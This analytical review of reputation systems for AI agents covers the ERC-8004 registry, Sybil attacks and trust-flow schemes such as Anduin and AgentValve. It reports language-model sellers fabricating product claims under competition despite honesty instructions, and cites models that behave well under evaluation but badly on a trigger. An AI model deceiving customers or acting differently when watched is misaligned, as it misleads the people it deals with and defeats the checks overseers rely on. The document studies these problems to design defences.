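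An agent's rating stays with its name, web address or digital wallet even when the agent's configuration changes. An owner can therefore earn good ratings with a careful, expensive configuration, then switch to a cheap or dishonest one. An owner can also copy a trusted agent's behaviour and offer a modified version, hoping that customers will trust the copy because it resembles the original.

Hu and colleagues add that the model itself learns nothing from a bad rating, and that the operator can erase any lesson kept in a prompt or a memory. They conclude that people should stop trying to build reputations for agents and instead set up restrictions and monitoring in advance.

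The point about names is right, and it applies to every kind of score discussed so far, but the conclusion is too strong. The paper says at one point that Friedman and Resnick proved cooperation collapses when names are free, although elsewhere it correctly reports their result about dues. It also treats a record as worthless if the agent's conduct can change, but the record's value depends on how often the agent changes. If the operator has a 2% chance of replacing the agent in each session, a rating from 35 sessions ago still has about an even chance of describing the current one. An investor can allow for this by giving older ratings less weight.

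That calculation works for routine updates, which happen regardless of the agent's reputation. But a dishonest owner will make the switch when the agent's record is at its best. Giving old ratings less weight then barely helps, because the most recent ones are all good, so the investor has to find out that the agent has changed.

### Expiring the evidence when a component changes

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) proposes that when an agent's version changes, customers should treat its earlier results as out of date and the agent should be evaluated again. The agent would publish its reliability at a task, along with the test behind the claim, the version tested and an expiry date. For example, it might claim 91% reliability for version 3.2, valid for 30 days.

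This answers much of the objection, as long as customers learn about the change. An honest operator can announce it, but Mittal acknowledges that a provider can silently replace the model behind an unchanged advertisement. A customer can check for silent changes by occasionally sending the agent tasks with known answers. How many tasks the customer needs depends on how different the old and new agents are. In Mittal's simulation, a good agent gets 92% of tasks right and its cheap replacement gets 55%. At those rates, a rule that requires at least eight correct answers out of ten would pass the good agent 96% of the time and the replacement 10% of the time.

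Such tests detect lost competence much better than dishonesty. An agent that plans to keep the money on the next large order can still answer every test question correctly. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which models behaved well under evaluation but badly when they met a trigger. Mittal's proposal mainly addresses agents that are overconfident and wrong, rather than agents that cheat.

Cancelling an agent's record at every update would also hurt honest operators. The agent would have to pay its dues again each time, which in the earlier example means losing 16, and an operator that improves its agent every month would take that loss every month. It would have a reason to delay updates, including security fixes, or to hide them. Cancelling only the evidence that the change makes doubtful would do less harm. A new model, for instance, gives the investor little reason to discard evidence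 about whether the owner pays its debts.

Cryptography could make it harder to change an agent secretly. Hu and colleagues suggest binding an agent's identity to its exact configuration, so that any change to the model, prompt, tools or memory triggers a new evaluation and resets the agent's reputation. They admit it is unclear how finely to define a configuration. An agent that keeps notes, for example, changes its memory in almost every conversation, so a rule that counted memory would constantly reset its reputation. If the rule ignored memory, an attacker could plant false entries that change the agent's behavior without affecting its reputation.

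Mittal's general condition for checks to work is that the extra cost of keeping up a false claim must exceed the gain from making it. In his simulation, reliability holds when this condition is met and collapses when it isn't. But he chose the reliabilities and costs himself and ran no language models, so the simulation only illustrates the theory. His proposal also assumes that identities last long enough to build up a history, so whitewashing needs a separate solution.

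### Whether models respond to a falling score

The claim that punishment cannot influence an agent is easier to test. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models write product listings in a simulated market and lowered the ratings of those that received complaints.

The market used real catalogues with 3,350 brands and about 794,000 products. Each selling model saw some of its product's true features and its rivals' listings, then wrote its own listing. A claim counted as fabricated if the full product record did not support it. Under competitive pressure, the four models fabricated 63% to 80% of the features they added, even when instructed to be honest. The models were Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2024 or 2025.

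The simulated platform could not check claims against the product records. It saw only complaints, some of them from satisfied buyers who complained by mistake. Its penalty was

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where c sets the overall severity, D is the complaint rate and r is the seller's reputation. The tolerance τ, about 7.5%, ignores the complaints that even honest sellers receive. The factor 1 + λr increases the penalty for well-rated sellers, because the model assumes that buyers question them less and so report fewer of their lies. With λ at about 3.6, a seller with a perfect rating loses 4.6 times as much as one with a rating of zero for the same excess of complaints.

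Honest sellers kept all of their sales under this rule, but only 89% without the tolerance. They kept 96% under a Beta reputation score.

The team compared four groups of sellers to see whether the penalty changed what they wrote. The first group faced no penalty and received no extra message. The second faced no penalty but received a general note asking them to reflect. The third received the same note and faced the penalty. The fourth faced the penalty and, each time their score fell, received a note telling them to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider what might have reduced them. This note did not mention honesty or fabrication.

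Sellers that got the general note fabricated about as much with the reputation penalty as without it. Sellers that got the specific note and kept it for the rest of the run fabricated less than those with the general note and no penalty, by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two open-weight models and by 17 and 34 points for the two closed ones. Sellers that did not keep the specific note went back to fabricating whenever their reputation recovered.

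Yang and colleagues describe the result as self-interested honesty, because sellers kept lying when there was no penalty. The experiment doesn't quite establish this. Sellers without a penalty never received the specific note, so the main comparison cannot separate the effect of losing sales from the effect of the note's wording. They also mention that a version of the note shown in every round made sellers honest both with and without a penalty. The wording may therefore have caused most of the honesty, with the falling score mainly triggering the note.

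Telling the sellers in every round's prompt that fabrication lowers reputation and that reputation affects sales was less effective than giving them the specific note after a loss. With the repeated explanation, the sellers often wrote about correcting themselves, but fabrication stayed near 50%. With the note, it fell to between 6% and 31%.

These results support Hu and colleagues' point that a model does not reliably change its conduct just because its rating falls. But they also show that a penalty can still work, because the operator loses sales and can respond by adding a note, saving the lesson or replacing the model. Even if the operator does nothing, fewer buyers go to the dishonest seller because of its low rating. Both effects require the seller to keep its name, as the sellers in this simulation did.

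### Attaching the record to the principal

If the operator is the one who responds to a penalty, the record should describe the operator, or other principal the agent acts for. A principal that swaps one model for another, or closes one agent and opens ten more, keeps the same record. Hu and colleagues accept that this works for today's commercial services, which have identifiable operators. They expect it to weaken as agents delegate to other agents, because the person blamed may have understood or controlled little of what happened. The approach fails completely for agents with no principal, such as abandoned agents that still run, or agents that control their own wallets and pay for their own computing.

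Despite these limits, reputation is still useful where an agent has a principal. Hu and colleagues say corporate reputation works because shareholders, executives and employees suffer when a company misbehaves. An agent run by a company has the same people behind it. An investor that cannot find anyone responsible for an agent can refuse to deal with it or ask for a deposit, which is at risk whoever owns the agent. Hu and colleagues grant that a large enough deposit could make mass-produced identities unprofitable. They object that this is economic regulation rather than reputation, but the distinction needn't matter to an investor who wants to be paid.

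A principal's record is weak evidence of whether a newly installed model is competent, so a careful investor would keep evidence of the model's competence separately and stop relying on it when the model changes. Owners can also escape a company's record if they can cheaply close the company and register another. The record then has to follow the owners, or the company has to put up money.

Payment systems already connect some agents to a responsible person. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026. Customers of two banks can authorise an agent to buy things with their cards. The merchant, the merchant's bank and the customer's bank can all recognise that an agent made the purchase, and the customer's bank knows who the customer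 is. This links the payment to the person the agent is buying for, but it does not give the merchant a record of how that person's agents have behaved elsewhere.

### Limits for newcomers, and who bears the cost

An investor can also deal with a stranger but limit how much the stranger can take. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations decide in advance which unknown counterparties their agents may deal with, how much can be at stake, what checks must come first, and when the agents should withdraw. They also recommend hard limits on how fast an agent can act and how much it can spend.

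An investor can base its limit for newcomers on the cost of a new name. If a name costs $50 and a cheat can steal 70% of what it handles, a limit of $71 per newcomer caps the theft at about $50, which leaves almost no profit. Running a thousand names at once doesn't help the cheat, because each name still costs about as much as it can steal. The limit has to cover everything a newcomer holds at one time, from all investors if possible. Otherwise the cheat can take $71 orders from a hundred investors under one name and steal from all of them.

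The investor can raise a newcomer's limit as the newcomer builds a record, but it should not assume that a long record justifies a stake of any size. In the example with fees worth 0.6 and theft worth 0.7, an agent that must pay to restart becomes dangerous above a volume of 0.446. The investor could cap the volume there, demand a deposit for anything larger, or pay higher fees so that honest work is worth more.

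All of these measures burden honest people. Limits are another form of dues, since a capable newcomer gets less work than it could do. Deposits exclude people who can't spare the money. Identity checks exclude people without the right documents and favour companies with a compliance department. Mittal also warns that reputation can entrench whoever entered the market first.

Tying every agent to a named principal also reduces privacy. Anyone who can read the records could work out which suppliers a company uses, what it is buying and whom it has fallen out with. Friedman and Resnick's irreplaceable names would reduce this problem, because a person could use a different name in each community and nobody could link the names. But any name that its owner cannot replace makes it harder to escape a bad record, both for cheats and for people whose record is wrong. A system that uses such names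 therefore needs a way to correct false entries.

### Where official standards stand

No official system yet provides such identities across the open internet. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues described the registries and reputation mechanisms for agents there as "largely immature". No central body has the authority to issue identities to all agents or to shut down those that misbehave, and because participation is voluntary, any registry will miss some agents. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to let their agents deal with others only through infrastructure the organisation relies on, and still to treat counterparties there as untrusted.

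In February 2026, the US standards institute NIST published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents and asked for comments. The paper proposes a project and imposes no requirements.

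## The ERC-8004 registry: a public record of agents in use

Official standards are still being discussed, but since 29 January 2026 anyone has been able to register an AI agent in a public registry called ERC-8004 and rate the agents in it. *What is ERC-8004?* (Uttam Singh, 2026), a guide from Alchemy, which sells blockchain services to developers, says that people from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed the registry in August 2025. The registry lets an agent look up a counterpart it has never dealt with, which private scores do not allow.

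### How the registry works

ERC-8004 runs on blockchains. A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers hold in identical copies. Anyone can read it, and anyone can add an entry by paying a small fee, but nobody can alter or delete earlier entries. People write to the ledger from accounts, which they control with secret keys. Creating an account is free and nobody checks who owns it, so one person can have thousands. A ledger can also store programs, which run the same way for everyone who uses them. ERC-8004 consists of three such programs:

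- **Identity registry.** This gives each agent a number and links it to a file that describes the agent. The number is a token that belongs to an account, and its owner can sell it.
- **Reputation registry.** This stores ratings of agents.
- **Validation registry.** This would record independent checks of an agent's work. The agent names a validator, which answers with a score from 0 to 100. The validator might repeat the job, with its own money at stake if it lies, or check a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced the result.

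Only the identity and reputation registries are in real use. In April, Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed the validation registry as running only on test networks. In September, Uttam Singh reported that the developers had withdrawn it for rework.

### One agent from registration to rating

Suppose a company wants to sell the services of an agent that summarises market data. With ERC-8004, a job would go roughly like this:

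1. The company pays a fee to the identity registry and receives a token, say number 4,205.
2. It links the token to a registration file with the agent's name, a description and the addresses at which other programs can reach it. The file can sit on an ordinary web server, where the company can edit it.
3. A buyer's agent finds number 4,205 in the registry, reads the file and looks up earlier ratings.
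4. The two agents agree on terms and the buyer pays, perhaps through x402, a system for paying for web services in digital dollars. None of this goes through ERC-8004.
5. The buyer's agent submits a rating of 95 with the tag "quality". It can also link to a file that contains a comment and a reference to the payment.

For each rating, the reputation registry stores the number, up to two tags and whether the reviewer has revoked it. The link to the comment file appears only in the ledger's log, together with a digital fingerprint that would reveal later edits to the file. The file usually sits outside the ledger and can disappear.

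The registry does not require a rated job to have taken place. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows a rating that agent 9382 received on Ethereum on 6 February. The score is 100, the tags are "privacy" and "transparent", and the comment is a general remark about how audits raise confidence in ERC-8004. Less than four minutes later, the same agent received another score of 100 with a remark about governance, and neither comment mentions a job.

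### Who may rate an agent

The designers have changed the rules on who may rate agents. The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required reviewers to register and to get permission from the agent they wanted to rate, and it kept ratings in files outside the ledger. A later draft, which Ethereum published, put ratings on the ledger, limited them to scores from 0 to 100 and let unregistered customers rate, but still required the agent's permission. The version now in use removes both the permission requirement and the score limit. Any account can rate any agent except one it owns or manages.

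If customers need an agent's permission to leave feedback, the agent could refuse those it expects to complain. Without that requirement, unhappy customers can always leave feedback, but so can rivals who were never customers. Neither rule stops an owner from praising their own agent from a second account.

Only the reviewer who gave a rating can revoke it. The registry then marks the rating as revoked and leaves it out of averages, but the entry stays on the ledger for anyone to inspect. Anyone, including the agent's owner, can attach a reply to a rating, for example to show that the customer got a refund. In *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, Yulin Liu (2026) found no revoked ratings among the 980 that the first 10,000 agents had received.

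The ratings belong to the token, not to the principal behind the agent. Anyone who buys a well-rated token also gets its history, and an owner with bad ratings can register again under a new number. Ownership changes are public, so an investor can check for them, but they are not always suspicious. On Base, for example, a platform called Nookplot registered 6,975 agents and transferred 6,909 of them to other accounts.

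### What the registered agents turned out to be

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three ledgers (Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base) from launch to 13 May 2026. They also downloaded the files the entries linked to and gathered data on fees and x402 payments.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
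| Agents with a valid file and a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with neither proof of payment nor a task link | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing theirs | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
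| Median cost of a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the 173,473 registrations were not working agents. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a registration file, as did 37% on Base. On BNB Smart Chain, most had valid files, but 49,187 agents, almost all on that chain, shared the description "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation". Liu found that 394 accounts owned the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum, all of which registered within eight hours. Only 72 of those agents had files that Liu could read.

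In their abstract, Xiong and colleagues call the services in the second row "live", but they counted services listed in the files without testing whether those services responded, so the share of working agents may be even lower. They also accepted only files with exactly the right type label, which could exclude some working agents. This makes little difference, because counting services in other files as well raises the shares only to 3.5%, 5.2% and 15.9%.

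An owner may register an agent just to reserve a number for later, so an empty registration is not necessarily dishonest. Ratings for empty registrations are stranger. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents, about two in five, had no link to a file, so a customer could not have learned from the registry what they did or how to reach them.

### Ratings without evidence of a job

A reviewer can include a payment reference or the name of the task in the comment file, but almost none did. Because these reviewers might still have been real customers, Xiong and colleagues also checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever sent anyone the kind of digital-dollar transfer that x402 uses. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings.

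This test is lenient in one respect, because it counts a payment to any recipient. But it misses customers who use free services, pay in another currency, or pay from one account and rate from another. In the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8004: Trustless Agents*, one builder describes a company that pays from the account of a custodian, a firm that holds its money. Such cases might explain some of the missing payments, but probably not enough to account for 94.9% of ratings.

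The numbers are also hard to compare. The registry accepts any number up to 10³⁸, positive or negative, and lets reviewers invent their own tags. Some ratings on Base record an agent's revenue, with an average of about 1,640. Sorting by tag does not solve this, because under the tag "review" on Ethereum, some reviewers apparently used a scale of 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100, so a score of 4 could be good or terrible.

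### What it costs to move an average

The reputation registry has a function that averages whichever ratings the reader selects, but it sets no official score. If an agent with a single rating of 85 receives a second rating of 100, its average rises to 92.5. A buyer that deals only with agents above 90 would now accept it. Posting the second rating on Ethereum costs about five and a half cents.

An agent with more ratings is harder to move. If it has n ratings with an average of m, then k extra ratings of 100 give an average of (nm + 100k)/(n + k). To reach a threshold τ, it needs

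k ≥ n(τ − m)/(100 − τ).

An agent with 100 ratings that average 85 needs 50 more to reach 90, which would cost $2.75 on Ethereum and 14 cents on Base. Few agents have close to 100 ratings. Among ratings that seemed to use a scale of 0 to 100, Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent needed one more to reach 90. Depending on the ledger, 68% to 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

This calculation assumes that readers ignore ratings above 100. If they don't, a single rating of 590 would lift the agent with 100 ratings to an average of 90. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have lowered that average to zero. The earlier draft's limit of 0 to 100 would have prevented both.

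Better formulas help only a little when records are this short. The median of 85 and 100 is 92.5, the same as the mean. The Beta formula gives less weight to a short record. If each rating counts as a fraction of a good dealing, the extra rating raises the agent's score only from 0.62 to 0.71. But nine ratings of 100 would raise it above 0.9, at a cost of about 50 cents on Ethereum.

Cheating is worthwhile only if a better score brings in more than the false ratings cost. Among the agents on Base that Xiong and colleagues could link to payments, the median amount received was $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a rating there. An agent's past income is a poor measure of what a cheat would gain from a higher score, and the figure leaves out payments that the team couldn't assign to a single agent. It does suggest that there was little to steal in the first few months. Xiong and colleagues did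 not examine whether false ratings had cost anyone money, or whether real ratings had made any agent behave better. The larger worry is that a false rating costs the same five cents however much the next job is worth.

### How the study identified coordinated reviewers

An account needs some of the ledger's own currency to pay fees, so someone has to send it the first coins. Xiong and colleagues looked up who first funded each reviewer's account, followed the chain of funders back to its origin, and grouped reviewers with the same origin, even across ledgers. They flagged the grouped reviewers as coordinated. Such coordination is a Sybil attack if one party controls the accounts and presents them as independent.

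But a shared funding source does not prove shared control. A currency exchange typically pays many customers from the same few accounts, so two strangers who bought their coins at one exchange can look coordinated. A platform that funds its users' accounts would have the same effect. The paper gives no error rate for the method and does not mention excluding exchange accounts.

Some of the paper's figures are consistent with false positives. On Base, 770 ratings declared a payment, and flagged reviewers wrote 713 of them. The team treats this as a sign that reviewers can put anything in the payment field. But according to the paper's appendix, 669 ratings on Base carried codes that match actual payments, nearly all into the shared account of one marketplace, so at least 612 of the flagged ratings pointed to a real payment. The reviewers may have paid their own agents or copied the codes from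 the public ledger, but they may also have been real customers whose first coins came from the same place.

False positives would greatly affect the last percentage in the table, the share of agents left with no ratings. Rated agents on Ethereum had an average of two ratings, so wrongly flagging one customer could erase an agent's whole record. On Base, the average reviewer rated about nine agents, so one mistake could affect all nine.

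The method can also miss coordinated accounts, since a careful operator could fund each one through a different exchange. The team left out accounts whose first coins came from a program, and then found a clear case of coordination among them. One operator on Base had used a program to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts did nothing afterwards.

The flagged groups' behavior is better evidence than their funding. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all ratings on that ledger. They gave exactly 70 in 73% of these ratings and posted 6,295 of them within 24 hours. The ratings were almost certainly automated. Automation can be legitimate, since a monitoring service might test many agents and post the results, but 20 accounts run by one service should not count as separate opinions.

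The flagged ratings affected scores differently on each blockchain. The team removed them and compared scores before and after for agents that still had other ratings. On Ethereum, the flagged ratings had raised the median agent's score by 11 points, which looks like inflation. On BNB Smart Chain they had lowered it by nine, and on Base they had made almost no difference.

So the exact shares of coordinated reviewers are somewhat uncertain, especially on Base. The conclusion that an investor cannot rely on the raw averages is much better supported, because it also rests on the missing payments, the ratings of empty registrations and the low cost of a false rating. *AgentValve* (2026), an October proposal for limiting the influence of fake identities, still relies on these measurements.

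### Who should do the filtering

In the draft that Ethereum published, the standard's designers acknowledge that fake accounts can inflate an agent's reputation. They describe the standard's contribution as making ratings public in a common format, and they expect others to build systems that judge the reviewers. The function that averages ratings lets readers choose which reviewers to count, and the version in use requires them to choose. According to Uttam Singh, participants in the early discussion argued that a single official score would encourage people to game it and would favour whoever controlled it.

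This division of labour is reasonable for an investor that already knows some good reviewers. It can count only their ratings, so fake ratings from anyone else have no effect. An investor that knows no reviewers has to decide which unfamiliar ones to believe about an unfamiliar agent. The designers expected other systems to judge reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues point out that these do not yet exist.

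Xiong and colleagues therefore want the standard itself to do more. They recommend that it:

- define a single test of whether an agent is live, and hide agents that fail it;
- fix a unit and a range for each tag, with one tag for an overall rating;
- replace the plain average with a median or an average that drops extreme values, and limit how much each reviewer counts (one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times);
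- require a verifiable payment or task for each rating, or at least report the ratings with and without evidence separately;
- make influence more expensive as the stakes rise, through a deposit that a false reviewer can lose or by giving more weight to reviewers who have paid more;
- cap the combined influence of reviewers with the same funder or verified identity, and stop accounts that an owner has funded from rating that owner's agents.

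The fixed ranges and the limit per reviewer would be easy to implement and would stop the crudest attacks. Requiring payments would give only limited protection, because an owner can pay its own agent from a second account and lose only the fees. A cap on each funder would treat all the customers of an exchange as one person. The standard could exempt exchanges, but a cheat could then use the exemption. The team disclosed its findings to the standard's proposers at Ethereum and revised the paper after hearing from them.

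Several developers have started to build on the registry. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes to combine an agent's ratings from different ledgers and to record lasting penalties, which ERC-8004 lacks. It would give full weight only to agents with at least 1,024 ratings, and half weight to an agent with one. At Base's median price, 1,024 ratings cost $2.76. In the discussion thread, the builder of OmniClaw, a payment tool for agents, describes a safer arrangement in which the agent looks up identities and ratings in the registry but follows its human owner's rules on how much it may spend and with whom.

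### Where the standard stands now

By September 2026 the two working registries were on more than twenty ledgers, according to Uttam Singh, though the standard was still a draft and could change again. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin and Chen, 2026) reports 386,665 registered identities, more than twice as many as Xiong and colleagues counted on three ledgers. The higher count is weak evidence of use because so many registrations are empty. An analysis on an Ethereum research forum, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, also found many inactive agents and concluded that the registry had not yet become a self-sustaining trust network.

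An agent's rating on one ledger barely predicts its rating on another. Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and the correlation between the two scores was only 0.05. Investors who check different ledgers may therefore see very different records for the same agent.

A working validation registry would add evidence that does not depend on reviewers' opinions. The developers of AgentChain report in the discussion thread that they have connected their system to the validation registry on a test network. An agent puts up money before it does a computing job, and anyone can challenge the result, normally within 24 hours. After a challenge, the two sides narrow their disagreement to a single step of the computation, which the ledger checks, and the loser forfeits its money. This can settle whether a computer ran a program correctly, but not whether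 a supplier sent the goods.

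## Ratings designed to withstand fake reviewers

For most jobs, an investor still depends on earlier customers' reports. In a registry like ERC-8004, one person can cheaply pose as any number of those customers. Several newer systems try to make this useless or expensive, mostly by counting only reviewers connected to a party the investor already trusts.

### Why a score that treats everyone alike is easy to fake

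*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) shows that without a central authority to certify identities, one party can always pose as many parties, except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions. If everyone had similar resources, which is one such assumption, an investor could ask all reviewers to solve a hard puzzle at the same moment, and each computer could answer for only one identity. But an attacker with a thousand computers could answer for a thousand identities.

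Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric score can resist Sybil attacks. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings, so that changing everyone's names would not affect it. Simple averages, counts of customers and the Beta formula are all symmetric when they include every reviewer.

An attacker can defeat a symmetric score by copying the whole market. Suppose there are 50 agents and the attacker's ranks last. The attacker creates 50 new identities and has them rate one another exactly as the originals did. The copy includes a twin of the best-rated agent, with identical ratings from reviewers whose own records are identical. A symmetric score depends only on the pattern of ratings, so it must rank the twin equal to the original, and the attacker owns an agent that ties for first place. Copying all 122,798 ratings that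 Xiong and colleagues counted on Base would cost about $330 at the median price, plus the cost of registering the agents.

### Starting from parties the reader already trusts

EigenTrust, a method published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, breaks the symmetry by naming a few trusted parties in advance. An imaginary inspector starts at one of these parties and repeatedly moves to a party that the current one trusts. At each step, the inspector has a fixed chance, a, of returning to one of the parties named in advance. A party's score is its share of the inspector's visits in the long run.

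Suppose honest parties give a fraction q of their trust to an attacker's identities, which trust only one another. The attacker's total share, S, must then satisfy

S = (1 − a) × [S + q(1 − S)], which gives S = (1 − a)q / (a + (1 − a)q).

If a is 20% and q is 1%, the attacker's identities together get 3.8% of the total score, whether there are ten of them or 10,000. If the inspector never returned to the trusted parties, it would eventually get stuck among the false identities, which would then get the entire score. The method therefore depends heavily on who chooses the trusted parties.

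Flow methods start from each buyer's own contacts and express trust as an amount. Suppose a buyer trusts A up to 10 units, and A trusts X, an attacker, up to 3. X creates 1,000 false identities that praise one another without limit. Any trust that reaches them has to pass from A to X, so they get at most 3 units in total.

If the buyer also trusts B up to 4 units and B trusts X up to 5, another 4 units can reach X, for a total of 7. In general, the most trust that can reach X equals the smallest total capacity of any set of links whose removal would cut X off from the buyer. Here that set is the link from A to X (3) and the link from the buyer to B (4). The attacker can add any number of links behind X, but it can raise the limit only by winning more trust from someone outside its network.

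### Anduin: trust inferred from payments

Few agents write reviews, and fewer still attach evidence. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore infers trust from payments agents have already made. Its dataset contains 66 million x402 payments worth $6.1 million in total, made over 157 days on 16 or 17 blockchains (the paper gives both counts). The median payment was one cent. The authors all worked at Circle, which issues the digital dollar used in most of these payments and so has a commercial interest in the approach.

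Anduin looks for customers in common. Suppose a buyer has paid provider P $4 and is considering provider Q, which it has never used. One other customer has paid $8 to each of them, and another has paid $1 to each. Anduin has three ways to turn this into a score for Q:

- **Strict flow** limits Q's score to what the buyer itself has spent with P, so Q gets 4.
- **The sum rule** lets each shared customer draw on the buyer's $4 separately. The larger customer contributes 4 and the smaller one 1, so Q gets 5.
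- **Amplified flow** doubles the buyer's $4 because two customers connect P with Q, and it lets either customer use the combined $8. The larger one can use all of it, so Q gets 8.

An attacker can create fake customers that pay its own provider, at the cost of only the transaction fees, which the paper puts at 1.7 cents each. But to raise the provider's score, those customers also have to pay providers that the buyer already uses, and the attacker doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker who spends m dollars this way can't raise its provider's score above m under any of the three rules, however many accounts it opens.

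The researchers tested the rules on 90 days of payments by trying to predict which new provider each buyer would pay next. They then calculated the least an attacker would have to spend to reach a given place in the rankings of all 813 buyers in the test. The standard similarity rule in the table counts the customers that a buyer and a provider have in common, regardless of how much they spent.

| Ranking rule | Buyers whose next new provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-25 place |
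|---|---|---|---|
| Strict flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Sum rule | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |
| Standard similarity rule | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |

The 813 buyers had spent $41,331 in total. First place under amplified flow cost the equivalent of 20% of that, 23 times as much as under the similarity rule. Resistance to fake reviewers depends on whether false connections cost real money. Starting from the buyer's own providers isn't enough, because the similarity rule does that too. Strict flow was expensive to attack, but it produced ties for 78% of buyers, so it wasn't much use for choosing a provider.

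The headline figures are Anduin's most favorable results. A buyer may look beyond the first name on the list, and a place in the top 25 cost about 68 cents per buyer, only 11 times as much as under the similarity rule. Protection was also weak for the biggest target, a buyer that had spent $12,612. An attacker could have taken first place in its ranking for $291, or 2.3% of that amount.

The sample was also narrow. Of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day period, 3,656 bought anything in the next 30 days, and only 813 of those tried a new provider that was eligible for the test.

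A more basic problem is that a payment doesn't show whether the customer was satisfied. Someone who pays a cheat once and never returns still improves the cheat's rating, and 51.1% of the buyer-provider pairs had only one payment between them. Ramji and colleagues also tried counting the days on which a buyer paid a provider, which gives more weight to repeat business. This raised the accuracy of amplified flow to 25.5%. They left it out of the main attack tests because an attacker would have to wait as well as pay, and they couldn't express the waiting as a monetary cost.

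### AgentValve: a limit on the money at risk

A buyer who finds a provider through Anduin can still pay any amount. *AgentValve* approves a payment only if enough unused trust connects the buyer to the provider.

Suppose again that the buyer trusts A up to 10 units and A trusts a provider up to 3. If the buyer pays the provider 3, AgentValve reserves 3 units on each link, and nobody else can use those units until the buyer reports how the job went. After a good report, AgentValve releases the units and adds a direct link worth 3 from the buyer to the provider. After a neutral report, it only releases them. After a bad report, it deletes them, so A no longer trusts the provider at all, and the buyer's trust in A falls to 7 because A made a bad introduction.

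At any moment, honest agents can lose no more to attackers than the total trust they have placed in them. The reservations stop a cheat from using the same 3 units to take orders from a hundred investors at once. In tests with up to 10,000 false identities, the amount at risk did not change, while under two simpler policies based on total feedback, it grew 10,000-fold. The constant result follows directly from the design, so the tests mainly confirm that the program works as intended.

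A hostile buyer can misuse bad reports to destroy trust between honest agents. AgentValve makes the buyer pay honest agents first and limits how many links a payment can cross. If the limit is six links, the buyer can destroy at most $5 of trust between honest agents for each dollar it pays them.

AgentValve's safeguards also block honest payments. The researchers built a network of 1,055 agents from Ethereum transactions and attempted 100 payments of up to about $12 between connected agents. For 44 of these, there was not enough trust to carry the payment by any route. AgentValve approved 50 payments when each path could have up to ten links, but only 13 when it was limited to a single path of two links. It approved nearly all payments in simulated networks with more connections, so the problem might shrink as a market grows.

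Approving a simple payment on Ethereum costs between 4 and 21 cents, which is far too much for the one-cent purchases in Anduin's data. AgentValve seems better suited to larger orders, where a buyer also has more to lose.

The limit also applies only to what a cheat can take at one time, so losses can add up. If a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the reporting deadline, AgentValve treats the silence as a neutral report and releases the trust, so the cheat can use it again. A cheat can also raise the limit by working honestly first, because each good report adds direct trust equal to the payment. After $1,000 of honest work, it could take up to $1,000 at once.

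### Cairn: a shared memory that fades

Anduin and AgentValve record very little about what went wrong in a deal. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a shared store in which agents rate tools, data sources and other agents. An agent looks up a service before using it and rates it from 0 to 1 afterwards. A rating based on actual use counts twice as much as one based on inspection. The agent can also add its reasons, measurements and a list of failures, but this evidence is optional and self-reported.

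Cairn starts from the Beta formula but halves the weight of old ratings every three days. If the remaining weight is n, Cairn's confidence in the average is n/(n + 3), and the published score is

confidence × average + (1 − confidence) × 0.5.

A single rating of zero lowers a new service's score only to 0.46. Ten perfect ratings on one day would instead raise it to 0.82, with a confidence of 0.77. After nine days without another rating, the score falls to 0.56 and the confidence to 0.29, just below the 0.3 that Cairn requires before it recommends anything. Bad ratings fade in the same way. Ten ratings of zero give a score of 0.18, which recovers to 0.44 in nine days, so a service that cheats can regain most of its lost score by going that long without a rating.

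Chard and colleagues tested the scoring in simulations where some agents gave wrong answers or false ratings. For agents that were sometimes wrong but rated others honestly, the final scores were on average within 0.017 of their true success rates. The system also caught 95% of agents that behaved well at first and then gave only wrong answers. Once caught, these agents received little work, so the evidence against them faded and other agents tried them again. Each time, more agents had to receive wrong answers before the system caught them again.

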